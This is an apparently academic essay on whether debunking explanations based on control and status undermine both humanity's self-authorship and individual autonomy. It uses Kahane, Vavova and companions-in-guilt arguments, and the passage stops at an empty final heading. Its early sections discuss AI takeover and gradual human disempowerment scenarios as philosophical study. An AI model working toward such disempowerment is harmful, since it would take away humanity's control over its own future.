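# Whether debunking collective self-authorship also debunks individual autonomy

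## The two values, the debunking argument and the reply to it

Collective self-authorship is humanity shaping its future through its own choices. Individual autonomy is a person running their life by their own choices and reasons. Many people value both independently of how well things turn out. They think a good life would lack something if somebody else had arranged it, and so would a good future that humanity played no part in shaping.

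Some critics argue that people want humanity to be in charge of its future because they need to feel in control and hate to rank below anyone. Neither motive, the critics say, is a sign that anything valuable is at stake, so the wish deserves little weight. Defenders reply that the same two motives seem to explain why people value running their own lives. If so, the critics must either give up their argument or be ready to apply it to individual autonomy as well.

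### A life and a future that others run well

Suppose a very able guardian manages the affairs of a grown woman, Marta. The guardian chooses her career, her city and most of the people she meets. As a result, Marta is healthier and happier than if she had chosen for herself, and she looks back on her life with satisfaction, though she had almost no part in shaping it.

Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Lovett and Zuehl describe autonomy in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* as the authorship of one's own life. People want to choose their partner, their work and their home, and would object to a lottery for any of these even if its results were as good as their own choices. On this view, approving of one's life is not enough for authorship. A life can match a person's aims through luck or a guardian's skill, but it expresses those aims only if the person's choices helped to cause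 it. So Marta's contentment does not settle whether she is missing something. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) defines autonomy a little differently, as the capacity to determine the course of one's life from one's own motives and without external control. Somebody could have that capacity without using it, but Marta lacks both the capacity and the authorship.

The collective case supposes that AI systems run human civilisation and do it well. They have ended most disease and all war. People still choose their jobs, their friends and where to live, but the systems decide which technologies to develop, how institutions change and what becomes of the species over the next thousand years. No person or group can take those decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this kind of outcome as a distinct possibility, in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but permanently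 lose influence over where civilisation goes. This would not require a revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slow route in which machines become the more competitive option in one social function after another until human influence disappears.

*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Humans suffer domination when AI systems hold illegitimate power over them, and incapacitation when they lose the capacity to build flourishing day-to-day lives. Humanity suffers disenfranchisement when it loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales mostly leaves open whether disenfranchisement is bad. The imagined future involves disenfranchisement and, by stipulation, no incapacitation. Without that stipulation, a reader who recoils from the case may only be reacting to the thought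 of losing control over their own life, which is a concern about individual autonomy.

In practice, too, people can lose collective self-authorship without losing individual autonomy. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025), a sceptical essay, grants that the loss would be very bad from the viewpoint of a unified humanity. But it argues that the median person has never had any control over the economy or the course of history, so the change might make little difference to most people's lives.

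It is less clear what it would mean for humanity to choose something than for Marta to choose something. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions. The paper therefore holds that control at this scale is best understood as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine the future. Lovett and Zuehl set a more demanding standard for a democratic state, which they call joint authorship. Several people are joint authors of something when it expresses intentions they hold together. These standards differ widely. A world under one human tyrant would not count as disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, since a human would still be steering, but hardly anyone would say that humanity was authoring its future.

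### Valuable for its own sake, or for its results

There are plenty of practical reasons to want people in charge. Marta knows things about her own tastes that no guardian could find out, and guardians die or turn greedy. AI systems that govern well this century may govern badly the next. Kulveit and colleagues are worried partly for practical reasons, since they think a permanent loss of influence could plausibly lead to human extinction or something close to it. A critic of collective self-authorship can accept all these reasons.

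The belief under attack is about final value, the value a thing has for its own sake and not only for its effects. Philosophers used to equate this with intrinsic value, but Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, argued for keeping them separate. According to *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999), a thing has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. Whether a good future is humanity's own work is a fact about how that future came about, which a list of all the happiness and knowledge in it would leave out. A value that depends on such a history may therefore be final without being intrinsic in the strict sense. Lovett and Zuehl use the word "intrinsic", but they mean only value that does not reduce to causal effects, and they allow a thing to have it by being part of some larger good.

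Lovett and Zuehl test for belief in final value by holding the results fixed and asking whether anything is missing. Their first case is a competent and benevolent dictator who prevents famine, keeps the peace and respects everyone's rights. Many readers will feel that the dictator's subjects still lack something, but that might only be because one person has power over the rest. The second case therefore has no dictator. A country replaces its legislature with an algorithm, written by a reliable deity, that takes in current social conditions and returns perfectly just laws. Lovett and Zuehl grant that an unjust society would have weighty reasons to make this change, but they think the citizens would still lose something of value, their part in authoring their common affairs. The same judgment, applied to humanity and AI systems instead of the country and the algorithm, is a belief in the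 final value of collective self-authorship.

A wish is neither true nor false, so strictly speaking, an argument about truth and evidence targets the belief that usually comes with the wish, namely that humanity's authorship of its future matters for its own sake.

### The control explanation and the status explanation

According to the control explanation, people hold this belief because they need to feel in control. Feeling that nothing one does affects what happens is unpleasant, and it can be so even when what happens is fine. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, start from the observation that people who hand over driving, investing or medical choices to machines still want a way to take control back, which they attribute to human nature. The critic argues that people who want humanity to have the final say over AI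 systems have the same desire on behalf of the species, and that this desire leads them to judge human authorship valuable. They would make that judgment about any powerful system outside human control, however well it governed.

The status explanation starts from a different motive. People dislike ranking below others, and AI rule would put every human being below something. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) argues that even a superintelligence devoted to human welfare would leave humanity unfree, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets". The critic suggests that readers who agree with this sentence are responding to the insult. Sparrow himself draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which a person is unfree whenever someone more powerful could interfere with them at will. "Status" in that tradition means the standing of a free citizen who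 can look others in the eye, not a high place in a ranking. But the status explanation is about why people agree with Sparrow, and most of his readers could agree out of wounded pride even if his theory is excellent.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), treating much fear of AI as "othering", something people do when they anticipate a conflict or a chance to dominate. Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructs the argument in steps: people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to behave worse and to have worse values; both expectations are false; so arbitrary partiality to one's own group best explains the extra fear. In this reconstruction, Hanson offers a psychological explanation only after rejecting the fears on their merits. The argument against collective self-authorship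 omits that step and goes directly from what causes the belief to the conclusion that it is unjustified, which is more ambitious and needs more care.

### The form of a debunking argument

A debunking argument aims to show that a belief is unjustified because of what causes people to hold it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces all such arguments to two premises and a conclusion:

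- *Causal premise.* Some cause explains why a person believes a claim.
- *Epistemic premise.* That cause is off-track: it does not track whether the claim is true.
- *Conclusion.* The person's belief in the claim is unjustified.

An off-track cause would produce the belief whether or not the belief was true. A coin flip is the plainest example, since nobody who learns that they formed an opinion by flipping a coin can go on holding it for that reason. Kahane's more lifelike example is the doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would have admired the opposite just as much. His paper is mainly about evolutionary causes, but he counts self-interest, vanity and other kinds of motivated thinking as ordinary material for debunking. The need for control and the concern for status fit there easily:

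1. The need for control, or the concern for status, explains why people believe that collective self-authorship has final value.
2. These motives would produce that belief whether or not collective self-authorship had final value.
3. So people's belief that collective self-authorship has final value is unjustified.

The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has off-track causes somewhere in its history. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't discredit relativity. Kahane therefore requires that the off-track cause exclude any influence that tracks the truth. It is not enough to show that a need for control first drew someone's attention to the question of who shapes the future. It is not even enough to show that the need originally produced the belief, if the person then looked for reasons, found good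 ones, and now believes because of them. The critic has to show either that no such reasons sustain the belief, or that the same motives also produced the person's confidence in the reasons, which Kahane calls rationalization.

Beliefs about final value are more vulnerable to debunking than most beliefs. As Kahane notes, reasons run out sooner or later, and in matters of value people often end up appealing to an intuition. In the writing on collective self-authorship, for example, Lovett and Zuehl rely heavily on the intuition that the country with the algorithm has lost something. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) argues for letting the will of humanity guide powerful systems, and it starts from a "normative belief" that humanity should be able to choose its own future. If the need for control produces these starting points, defenders of collective self-authorship may have little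 else to support their view.

The epistemic premise also holds only if there is a truth about value independent of people's attitudes, since otherwise there is no such truth for a motive to miss. Kahane argues that debunking arguments in ethics rely on this assumption, which usually goes unnoticed, and that they have no force against someone who thinks human concerns are the source of value.

### Unjustified does not mean false

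If the argument works, it removes support for the belief but leaves open whether the belief is true. Someone who learns that the kitchen clock stopped yesterday loses their reason for thinking it is ten past four, though it may still be ten past four. Philosophers call this kind of discovery an undermining defeater. Kahane says explicitly that debunking arguments don't, on their own, show that a claim is false.

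This restraint also separates debunking from the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Kahane gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have suffered from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Some have suggested that the disease gave rise to Marx's views on alienation. Even if it did, that alone would be no reason to reject them. Marx gave reasons for his views, and a critic has to find fault with those reasons. Dismissing collective self-authorship by calling its defenders control freaks would be the same mistake. A debunking argument avoids it by concluding only that certain people lack justification, and by arguing that, because of the off-track cause, good reasons had no role in forming their view.

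Undermining one view also doesn't support its opposite. A critic who believes that only the quality of the future matters, and not who shapes it, needs grounds for that belief and should check whether a comparable motive lies behind it, perhaps a wish to be looked after. So getting from "this belief is unjustified" to "this wish deserves little weight" takes more argument than it seems to. Debunking an intuition returns a person to the confidence they would have had without it, which may be well above zero on an open question in ethics.

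### The companions-in-guilt reply

The philosopher J. L. Mackie held that all moral judgments are mistaken, and in 1977 he advised his opponents to look for "companions in guilt". The name now covers any reply that an argument against one thing applies equally to something else we have good reason to keep. Cowie and Rowland give a toy example in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the strategy. Someone argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree so much about morality. But people also disagree about the age of the earth, which most put at about 4.5 billion years and some at about 6,000, and neither group concludes that the earth has no age. Disagreement alone therefore cannot show that there are no facts.

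Applied to the present dispute, the reply runs:

1. The need for control and the concern for status also explain why people believe that individual autonomy has final value.
2. So if the debunking argument succeeds against collective self-authorship, it succeeds against individual autonomy too.
3. But the belief that individual autonomy has final value is in good standing.
4. So the debunking argument against collective self-authorship fails.

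Step 2 is the parity premise, the claim that the argument applies equally to both values. Step 1 isn't enough to establish this. The motives might fully explain why people want humanity in charge but explain only a small part of why Marta wants to choose her own career. Or they might explain both desires to the same degree, while individual autonomy has further support that collective self-authorship lacks. Parity requires that the motives explain both desires to about the same degree and that no separate justification saves only one of the values from the argument.

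Cowie and Rowland break replies of this type into two claims. The *companionship claim* is that the argument also applies to the companion. The *costliness claim* is that giving up the companion would be implausible enough to count against the argument. Here, steps 1 and 2 are the companionship claim and step 3 is the costliness claim. Cowie (2018), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, adds that this implausibility comes in degrees. An argument that would also rule out all knowledge of the external world has plainly gone wrong, but this is less plain for one that would also rule out beauty, because a determined sceptic about morality may be happy to give up beauty.

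Individual autonomy falls somewhere between these. Much of liberal ethics and some current thinking about AI design rely on it, and *When Autonomy Breaks* treats its loss as a harm that no reward could adequately compensate for. But a philosopher who thinks only welfare has final value already denies that autonomy does, so debunking it would not trouble them. Cowie similarly observes that people who deny all moral facts can also deny facts about what is good for a person without seeing any damage to their overall view.

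Step 3 also has a weakness. Most people are very certain that it matters to run one's own life, but if the need for control produced that certainty, citing it in defence of individual autonomy begs the question. Kahane makes the general point that an impression of certainty might itself have a debunking explanation. The defender needs some other reason to think that individual autonomy is valuable, or at least a reason to trust this certainty more than the critic's premises.

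The reply above works by analogy, since the two beliefs have the same cause and the critic holds that this cause discredits one of them. Cowie contrasts this with replies by entailment, in which one claim depends on the other. Lovett and Zuehl's account can be used to build a reply by entailment, because they explain the value of collective self-government as a special case of the value of autonomy. If joint authorship of common affairs is a form of authorship of one's life, then nobody can hold that authorship of one's life is valuable for its own sake and deny that joint authorship is valuable.

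The entailment version would do more for collective self-authorship than the analogy could. It would give people a reason to believe in the collective value even if their original reaction came from a need for control, since they could infer it from something they already had grounds to accept. But it is also harder to establish. Lillehammer, in *Companions in Guilt Strategy*, warns that entailments are difficult to prove and often cover less than their users want. Lovett and Zuehl's argument covers less than is needed here because it is about citizens of a democracy, who share institutions through which they can form joint intentions, and humanity as a whole has very few such institutions. Lillehammer also warns that replies by analogy face a different problem, which is that everything resembles everything else in some respect. The shared feature has to be the one that matters to the dispute,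 and other differences can outweigh it. Two beliefs with a common cause may still differ in how much else supports them.

### Three ways out

Someone drawn to the debunking argument can respond to the reply in three ways. They can deny that the two cases are alike and adopt selective debunking, which rejects the belief about humanity but keeps the belief about persons. They can accept the parity premise and give up both beliefs. Or they can accept parity, keep individual autonomy, and reject the original argument because it overgeneralizes, meaning that it undermines more than its proponent intended or can accept.

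Logic alone does not settle which of these to accept. Cowie and Rowland stress that replies of this type can run in either direction. One person may conclude that the argument fails because the companion is in good standing, while another may conclude that the companion is not in good standing because the argument succeeds. Which conclusion is more reasonable depends on whether the case for the debunking premises is stronger than the case for individual autonomy.

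The strength of the reply depends heavily on the parity premise, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that belief in individual autonomy is justified. If they are also certain of parity, they can give the debunking argument at most a 10 per cent chance of being sound, because if it were sound, belief in autonomy would be unjustified too. If they are only 70 per cent confident of parity, the ceiling rises to 40 per cent, which is the 10 per cent chance that belief in autonomy is unjustified plus the 30 per cent chance that the two cases differ. Whatever the figures, doubt about parity weakens the reply as much as the same amount of doubt about autonomy does.

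Even if the reply is sound, it shows only that the debunking argument has a false premise. Cowie and Rowland point out that a reply of this type cannot identify which one. The causal premise may be false because people value authorship for reasons that have little to do with control or status, or the epistemic premise may be false because wanting control is, at least sometimes, a way of noticing something that really is good. The reply might also succeed against only one of the two explanations, if the need for control explains both values but the concern for status explains only the collective one.

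A sound reply would not show that collective self-authorship has final value, either. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that the philosopher Richard Joyce makes a similar point about morality in the same collection, where he argues that defeating one argument for a position does not defeat the position itself. A critic who loses the debunking argument could still hold that humanity is not the sort of thing that can author anything. Cowie also doubts whether arguing through a companion is generally worthwhile, since the claim that two cases are alike often turns out to be as complex and contested as the premises it was meant to avoid. That is a good reason to test the premises directly as well as the comparison.

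To judge the dispute, then, a person has to answer these questions, and it is easiest to take them in this order:

1. What would show that a debunking argument proves too much, and can anyone stop such an argument short of discrediting all beliefs about value?
2. Does the need for control explain the belief in collective self-authorship, the belief in individual autonomy, both or neither?
3. Does the concern for status explain the same beliefs, and to the same degree?
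4. Would these motives produce the beliefs whether or not they were true, or do they sometimes lead people to what is valuable?
5. Does individual autonomy have support that owes nothing to either motive?
6. Do the differences between one person and the whole of humanity justify keeping the one value and giving up the other?
7. If both beliefs lose their support, what should people who relied on them do?

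## How to tell whether a debunking argument proves too much

Philosophers often accuse debunking arguments of proving too much, sometimes unfairly. *Moral Disagreement, Anti-Realism, and the Worry about Overgeneralization* examines this accusation as it applies to the argument from disagreement against moral facts. Opponents say that argument would also rule out objective facts in physics or history, or else undermine its own conclusion. The paper finds both objections rather weak. An argument that seems to debunk too many beliefs may only need to be stated more carefully, so it helps to identify why it covers so many.

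### A standard that no belief could meet

Every debunking argument needs a principle that links the origin of a belief to whether anyone may go on holding it. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, contrasts two candidates:

- *No Good.* Nobody can rationally keep a belief without a good reason to think it true.
- *Good.* Nobody can rationally keep a belief in the face of a good reason to think it mistaken.

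Vavova compares the difference to that between "guilty until proven innocent" and "innocent until proven guilty". It matters because a good reason has to be independent of whatever is in question. Debunkers do not let people defend a suspect belief by appealing to that same belief, and Vavova thinks they are right. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied to evolutionary debunkers that our evolved moral beliefs are true by luck, but anybody could defend any belief that way.

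With that requirement in place, even eyesight cannot satisfy No Good. People can check their eyes against their ears, but they cannot give a reason to trust the senses as a whole without using beliefs that came through them. Excluding those beliefs rules out all of science, including the theory of evolution, and leaves nothing to check the senses against. No Good then implies that nobody may believe there is a table in the room. This sceptical result follows without the story about evolution, so that story no longer plays any part in the argument.

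This suggests testing a debunking argument by removing its causal story and checking whether the argument still works. A critic might complain that nobody can show that humanity's authorship matters without eventually appealing to a feeling that it does. That may well be true, but it is probably also true of the value of Marta's choosing her own career and the badness of toothache. The complaint doesn't depend on the need for control, so it supports scepticism about value in general rather than about collective self-authorship in particular.

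Under Good, the critic has to produce evidence of error. Vavova uses "mistaken" to mean false, which is more than a debunking argument normally shows. Vavova also mentions a variant in which a person has good reason to think that their evidence does not support the belief. Epistemologists disagree more about this variant, but it is closer to what the critic of collective self-authorship wants to say, because a belief can have a motive behind it and still be true.

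The insensitivity principle also fails, though less obviously. According to this principle, which Cosker-Rowland (2019) finds in Kahane, among others, in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, people lose their justification for a belief if they would have held it even had it been false. Suppose a jury has eyewitnesses, fingerprints and DNA evidence against a defendant. The jurors would have believed the defendant was guilty even if the defendant were innocent and a vast conspiracy had planted all the evidence. The principle therefore implies that they are not justified in convicting, which is absurd, because nobody has any reason to think there was a conspiracy.

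Cosker-Rowland's repaired principle requires such a reason. A footnote adds a further condition, and with it the principle reads roughly as follows. A person can no longer rest a belief on how things seem to them if:

1. there is good reason to think that some cause operated and made the claim seem true to them;
2. they should accept that this cause would have made the claim seem true even if it were false; and
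3. there is good reason to think the cause irrelevant to the claim's truth, and this reason does not depend on a view about the claim itself.

An example that Cosker-Rowland takes from Vavova shows how the first two conditions work. Blake watches a video, reads some data on virtual reality therapy for anxiety, and concludes that the therapy is effective. The experimenters then tell her that the video contained subliminal cues for half the participants, and that everyone who saw the cues came to believe the therapy works. They cannot tell her which video she saw. She should stop relying on her reading of the data, even though she may have read it correctly. If the chance of priming had been one in a thousand, she could have kept relying on it. Cosker-Rowland does not set a threshold but suggests more than one half for readers who want a figure. The chance that Blake was primed is probably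 higher than that, because every primed participant came to believe the therapy works and presumably some unprimed participants did not.

The third condition covers a different kind of case. Alex went to medical school and therefore believes that vaccines work. A friend who thinks that medical schools teach myths about vaccines cannot debunk her belief by pointing out where she got it, because this view of medical schools depends on already thinking that vaccines don't work.

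All three conditions constrain the critic of collective self-authorship. The critic must have good reason to think that a need for control produced the belief. It is not enough that it could have, as a conspiracy could have produced the fingerprints. The third condition may be the hardest to meet. A critic who holds that only welfare has final value will naturally regard the need for control as irrelevant to whether authorship has final value, but is then in the same position as Alex's friend. The critic needs grounds for calling that need irrelevant that someone undecided about authorship could accept.

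None of these conditions mentions persons or groups, so they apply in the same way to individual autonomy. An argument against humanity's self-authorship can therefore still extend to Marta's autonomy, even though the repair stops an argument against one belief from extending to all beliefs.

An argument can also call so many beliefs into question that none are left to judge it by. Vavova points out that we need some idea of which moral beliefs are true before we can decide that evolved ones differ from them. For example, we can recognise that suspicion of people who look different may have been adaptive but is still wrong. Someone who has set aside every moral belief cannot recognise this, since for all they know morality could be about anything. Vavova concludes that the more ambitious a debunking argument is, the less potential strength it has, and calls this the "Inverse Rule of Debunking".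 Similarly, disagreeing about abortion with a friend who shares your other moral views is more unsettling than disagreeing about it with a psychopath.

By this rule, an argument that debunked both collective self-authorship and individual autonomy would still be fairly modest, because it would leave beliefs about welfare, knowledge, friendship and fairness available for judging whether the need for control misleads people. Defenders therefore have to argue that losing autonomy is itself unacceptable, since an argument can debunk autonomy without leading to general scepticism.

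### How broadly to describe the cause

The same motive can go under several descriptions, and the choice among them decides which beliefs fall.

| Description of the cause | Collective self-authorship | Individual autonomy | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human need | falls | falls | falls |
| A need to feel in control | falls | falls | stands |
| A wish for control through one's group | falls | stands | stands |

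All three descriptions could be true of one person at the same time. The broadest is too broad, because needs influence nearly everything that people value. People's need for company surely helps explain why they believe friendship is good, but hardly anyone thinks less of friendship for that reason.

Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, describe a trade-off that explains why broad debunking arguments are tempting. A debunker has to show both that a belief rests mainly on some process and that the process is defective. But processes that explain a great many moral beliefs tend to be respectable, and plainly defective ones tend to explain few. For instance, the order in which researchers present moral dilemmas sometimes affects people's answers, though it shouldn't, and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used this as evidence against moral intuitions. Kumar and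 May find, however, that in the vast majority of the studies he cites, the order did not shift the average answer from one side of the question to the other. An influence of that size may be a reason to re-examine a belief but not to abandon it.

The critic of collective self-authorship faces the same trade-off. A general need for control might explain a lot, but it is not obviously disreputable. Wounded pride at taking orders from a machine is disreputable, but the critic would have to show that people's belief rests mainly on it.

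The narrow description, "a wish for control through one's group", spares Marta, but it is right only if the group makes a difference to how the motive works. Suppose a thermometer reads three degrees too high in the kitchen. Its owner can't keep trusting it in the bedroom just by calling the fault "reading high in kitchens". That description would be correct if something about kitchens, such as steam, caused the error, and the owner can find out by testing the thermometer in the bedroom. Likewise, if people have a general need for control that affects their opinions about careers as well as about humanity, the narrow description only picks out the case that someone happened to examine.

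Researchers could test this by describing cases in which people control their affairs personally, through a family, through a country or through humanity as a whole, with the same results in every case. They could ask participants whether anything valuable is lost when that control ends, and measure how strongly each participant needs to feel in control and how strongly each identifies with the group. If the need for control predicted answers about persons and about humanity equally well, the middle row of the table would be right. If it predicted answers about humanity only among people who identify strongly with humanity, and didn't predict answers about persons, the critic would have good evidence for the bottom row.

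It would be better still to temporarily alter people's sense of control and see which beliefs change, because a correlation might have some other cause. If attachment to the group fully predicted the beliefs and the need for control didn't predict them at all, the control explanation would be false, and the critic would need a different argument, about partiality.

When someone describes a motive in a way chosen to spare a favourite belief, an equally good description usually debunks that belief and spares the one under attack. For example, "a wish for control through one's own choices" debunks individual autonomy but not collective self-authorship. If the evidence supports this description as well as it supports the critic's, then it supports neither over a plain need for control.

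### The attempt to debunk the rivals of utilitarianism

The best-known attempt in ethics to debunk one group of moral beliefs and keep another comes from some utilitarians, who hold that the right act is whichever produces the most welfare, counting everyone equally. Their argument begins with two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, a bystander can save them by turning the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, the bystander can save them only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Many people accept turning the trolley but reject pushing the man.

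Joshua Greene, a psychologist, and Peter Singer, a philosopher, attribute the difference to evolution. Our ancestors lived in small groups where violence meant hitting, pushing or strangling, so people evolved a strong revulsion at those acts but not at pulling levers. Singer argues that how long a method of killing has been available is morally irrelevant, so we should not trust the intuition against pushing. But he thinks the judgement that five deaths are worse than one has no such evolutionary origin, because natural selection would not have favoured concern for strangers.

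Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek extended the argument in 2012. According to Cosker-Rowland, they newly targeted the beliefs that people have special reason to favour themselves and their own children. Both beliefs would have helped their holders to leave descendants. They exempted the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. They argued that evolution could not have selected people to find this principle self-evident.

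Critics of this argument mostly accept its evolutionary story but object that the intuitions it spares may be open to debunking too. Kahane points out that utilitarianism is empty without an account of welfare, and that "pain is bad" and "pleasure is good" are among the most obvious candidates for an evolutionary explanation. Without those beliefs, utilitarians have a principle of impartiality but no account of welfare to apply it to. The philosopher Folke Tersman suggests that the impartial intuitions may come from the Christian heritage of Western ethics. He thinks a debunker has to show that the spared intuitions have no debunking explanation, or only inferior ones.

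Vavova argues that the evolutionary story is either unnecessary or too strong. Most of us can see without empirical research that it is hard to find a moral difference between killing by lever and killing by hand. If we are confident of that, we don't need a story about our ancestors. If we aren't, and the argument depends entirely on the story, then the story is not selective enough, because evolution has also influenced the beliefs that support utilitarianism.

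The same dilemma applies to collective self-authorship. Someone who is already sure that a good future is no worse if humanity has no part in shaping it doesn't need the psychology of control, and should defend that view on its merits. But anyone who is unsure, and wants to use the psychology to decide, needs to show that it does not count equally against running one's own life.

Vavova accepts that debunking can succeed. Recruiters tend to prefer candidates with stereotypically white names to candidates with stereotypically black ones, even when their CVs are identical. The recruiters accept that a name is irrelevant to the job, and the pattern is easy to establish, so they have good reason to distrust their judgements. Kumar and May recommend this type of argument, in which data show that people treat cases differently even though the cases are alike by their own standards. Nobody can yet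 make such a neat argument about authorship, because the parties dispute whether it matters who steers. But one could look for details that everyone agrees are irrelevant. If people felt a loss when the governing AI had a commanding voice, but not when an equally powerful one worked unnoticed in the back offices of government, they would have grounds to distrust the feeling.

### Blades of grass

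Another of Kahane's objections to Singer concerns beliefs that grow out of other beliefs. Suppose a man spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that this is arbitrary because his backyard isn't special, and that if he counts any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting the grass in one backyard is pointless, counting the rest is pointless too.

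Kahane sees Singer's impartial concern for everyone as a reasoned extension of concern for relatives. If the origin of concern for relatives discredits it, extending it to everyone does not help. Greene is uncomfortable that an accident of evolution leads us to neglect distant strangers. Kahane answers that we could end this discomfort by caring about everyone or by caring about no one, and that debunking concern for relatives favours caring about no one.

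Applying this to authorship depends on which value is the backyard, the one from which the other is derived. The more natural answer is individual autonomy. A person first cares about running their own life, then reasons that humanity too should run its affairs. Lovett and Zuehl's account of democracy similarly derives the value of joint authorship from the value of authoring one's own life. Debunking individual autonomy would then remove the support for the collective value, but debunking the collective value would leave individual autonomy untouched. The critic could say that the mistake lies in the extension, perhaps because humanity is too unlike a person, and still accept Marta's claim to choose her own career. So if individual autonomy is the backyard, the blades-of-grass argument does not help defenders of collective self-authorship. They still need an independent argument that the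 need for control discredits both beliefs.

Belief in individual autonomy could also depend on belief in collective self-authorship. The ancient Greeks applied the word "autonomy" to cities that made their own laws before anyone applied it to persons, and someone might value their own independence as a small-scale version of a free people's. Debunking that person's belief about cities and nations would also debunk their belief about their own life. But the history of the word does not show that many people reason this way, and most would give up a theory about humanity much more readily than their claim to choose whom they marry.

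A third possibility is that one need produces both beliefs, and neither belief rests on the other. The blades-of-grass argument then does not apply. Whether debunking one belief also debunks the other depends on how much of each the need explains.

Whether a debunking argument also threatens a belief someone wants to keep depends on what they would cite to defend it. If they would cite the debunked belief, they need other support, which independent arguments for individual autonomy might provide.

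Kahane's example makes extension look worse than it is in one respect. We already know that counting grass is pointless, whereas a debunked belief is only unsupported and might still be true. If someone extends that belief, the extension is unsupported too, but the debunking hasn't shown that they value something worthless.

### When a critic may spare one belief

Cosker-Rowland grants, for the sake of argument, that the utilitarians' particular arguments prove too much, but denies that all selective debunking arguments must do so. Tersman demands too much of what a debunker has to establish about the spared beliefs. A debunking story is possible for almost any belief, just as a conspiracy is possible in almost any trial, and under the repaired principle the mere possibility doesn't undermine the belief. The debunker needs only the premise that there is no good reason to think an off-track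 cause produced the spared beliefs, which Cosker-Rowland calls a vindicatory premise. Demanding proof of a good origin would also risk a regress, as Regina Rini has argued, because the proof would need a good origin too.

Cosker-Rowland's main example is the view that people have reason to do only what serves some desire or aim of their own. Philosophers who hold this view usually defend it on abstract grounds, such as a parallel between reasons for action and reasons for belief. It is hard to see how drawing that parallel would have helped anyone's ancestors survive, so these philosophers could debunk some rival beliefs without debunking their own. Cosker-Rowland concludes that selective arguments can remove particular kinds of reasons, such as reasons to punish wrongdoers as an end in itself, but have not established one whole moral theory over another.

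For the dispute about authorship, the vindicatory premise would be that there is no good reason to think a need for control produced people's belief in individual autonomy. The critic does not have to trace that belief to a faculty for detecting value, so the premise requires less than defenders sometimes suppose. But if the evidence for the control explanation comes mostly from people's attachment to running their own lives, the critic's own evidence is a good reason to think a need for control produced the belief in individual autonomy too, which contradicts the premise.

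Cosker-Rowland also argues that debunkers should identify beliefs by their basis as well as their content. Alice, who was never in the experiment, thinks that virtual reality therapy works because she has read the research on it. The problem with Blake's belief gives her no reason to doubt her own, even though they believe the same thing. It may therefore be a mistake to ask whether the belief in individual autonomy survives debunking, as if everyone held it for the same reason. One person may hold it purely because losing control feels bad, and another because of an argument that would convince someone without that feeling. Belief in collective self-authorship could also have a different basis in different people.

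Wiegman (2017), in *The Evolution of Retribution*, avoids overreach differently, by attacking only the belief that something has value apart from its consequences. He starts from an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which anonymous players in groups of four could invest in a shared project. Each player had 20 units of money, and each unit invested paid 0.4 units to every member of the group, so each player did best by investing nothing while the others invested. After six rounds, 58.9 per cent were investing nothing. When players could pay to fine one another, 77.8 per cent invested at least 15 units in the sixth round. Players still imposed fines in the last round, when nobody could gain from better behaviour later.

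Wiegman suggests that anger drives this behaviour and may have evolved because punishing people deters freeloading. If so, anger makes punishment feel right whatever its results, even though we evolved to feel this way because punishment tended to deter freeloading. The feeling may then be a fair guide to whether punishment is useful, but it is no evidence that punishment has value apart from its usefulness.

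The same reasoning applies to authorship. Suppose people evolved a need for control because those who controlled their own affairs generally fared better. Their sense that being in charge matters regardless of its results would then exist because of those results, so it would be poor evidence that being in charge has final value. This seems to apply to Marta's choice of career at least as much as to humanity's choice of future. If the supposition is right, Wiegman's kind of argument debunks belief in the final value of both individual autonomy and collective self-authorship, but not most other beliefs about value.

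The argument may also debunk the belief that pain is bad in itself, since that belief too posits a value that doesn't derive from anything else. Wiegman replies that survival and other biological goods could partly constitute moral goods such as flourishing, whereas the value an act has apart from its consequences cannot consist of those consequences. A defender of autonomy could use this reply by saying that running one's own life is part of flourishing. A debunker would then have to explain why the value of authorship is like that of punishment and not like that of the absence of pain.

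Hanno Sauer is more pessimistic about selective debunking arguments than Cosker-Rowland is. He discusses their scope in *Debunking Contained* (2018), a chapter of his book. Klenk's review of the book, titled *Hanno Sauer, Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, reports that Sauer doubts these arguments mainly because they overgeneralize so easily. A case against collective self-authorship might do so if it relies on evidence that the need for control distorts judgement in general. The more of this evidence a critic collects, the stronger the case becomes, but the harder it is to believe that the distortion affects only beliefs about collective self-authorship.

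Sauer also distinguishes the scope of a debunking argument from its depth, which is how unreliable it claims the targeted beliefs are. They may be thoroughly, frequently or only somewhat unreliable. A critic could use this distinction to soften the dilemma. If the need for control makes judgements about authorship only somewhat unreliable, people should be less confident in both collective self-authorship and individual autonomy, but the belief that started with more support could remain justified even if the other did not. But such a shallow argument would also undermine the wish for human self-rule less than the critic probably wants.

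### If value depends on what people care about

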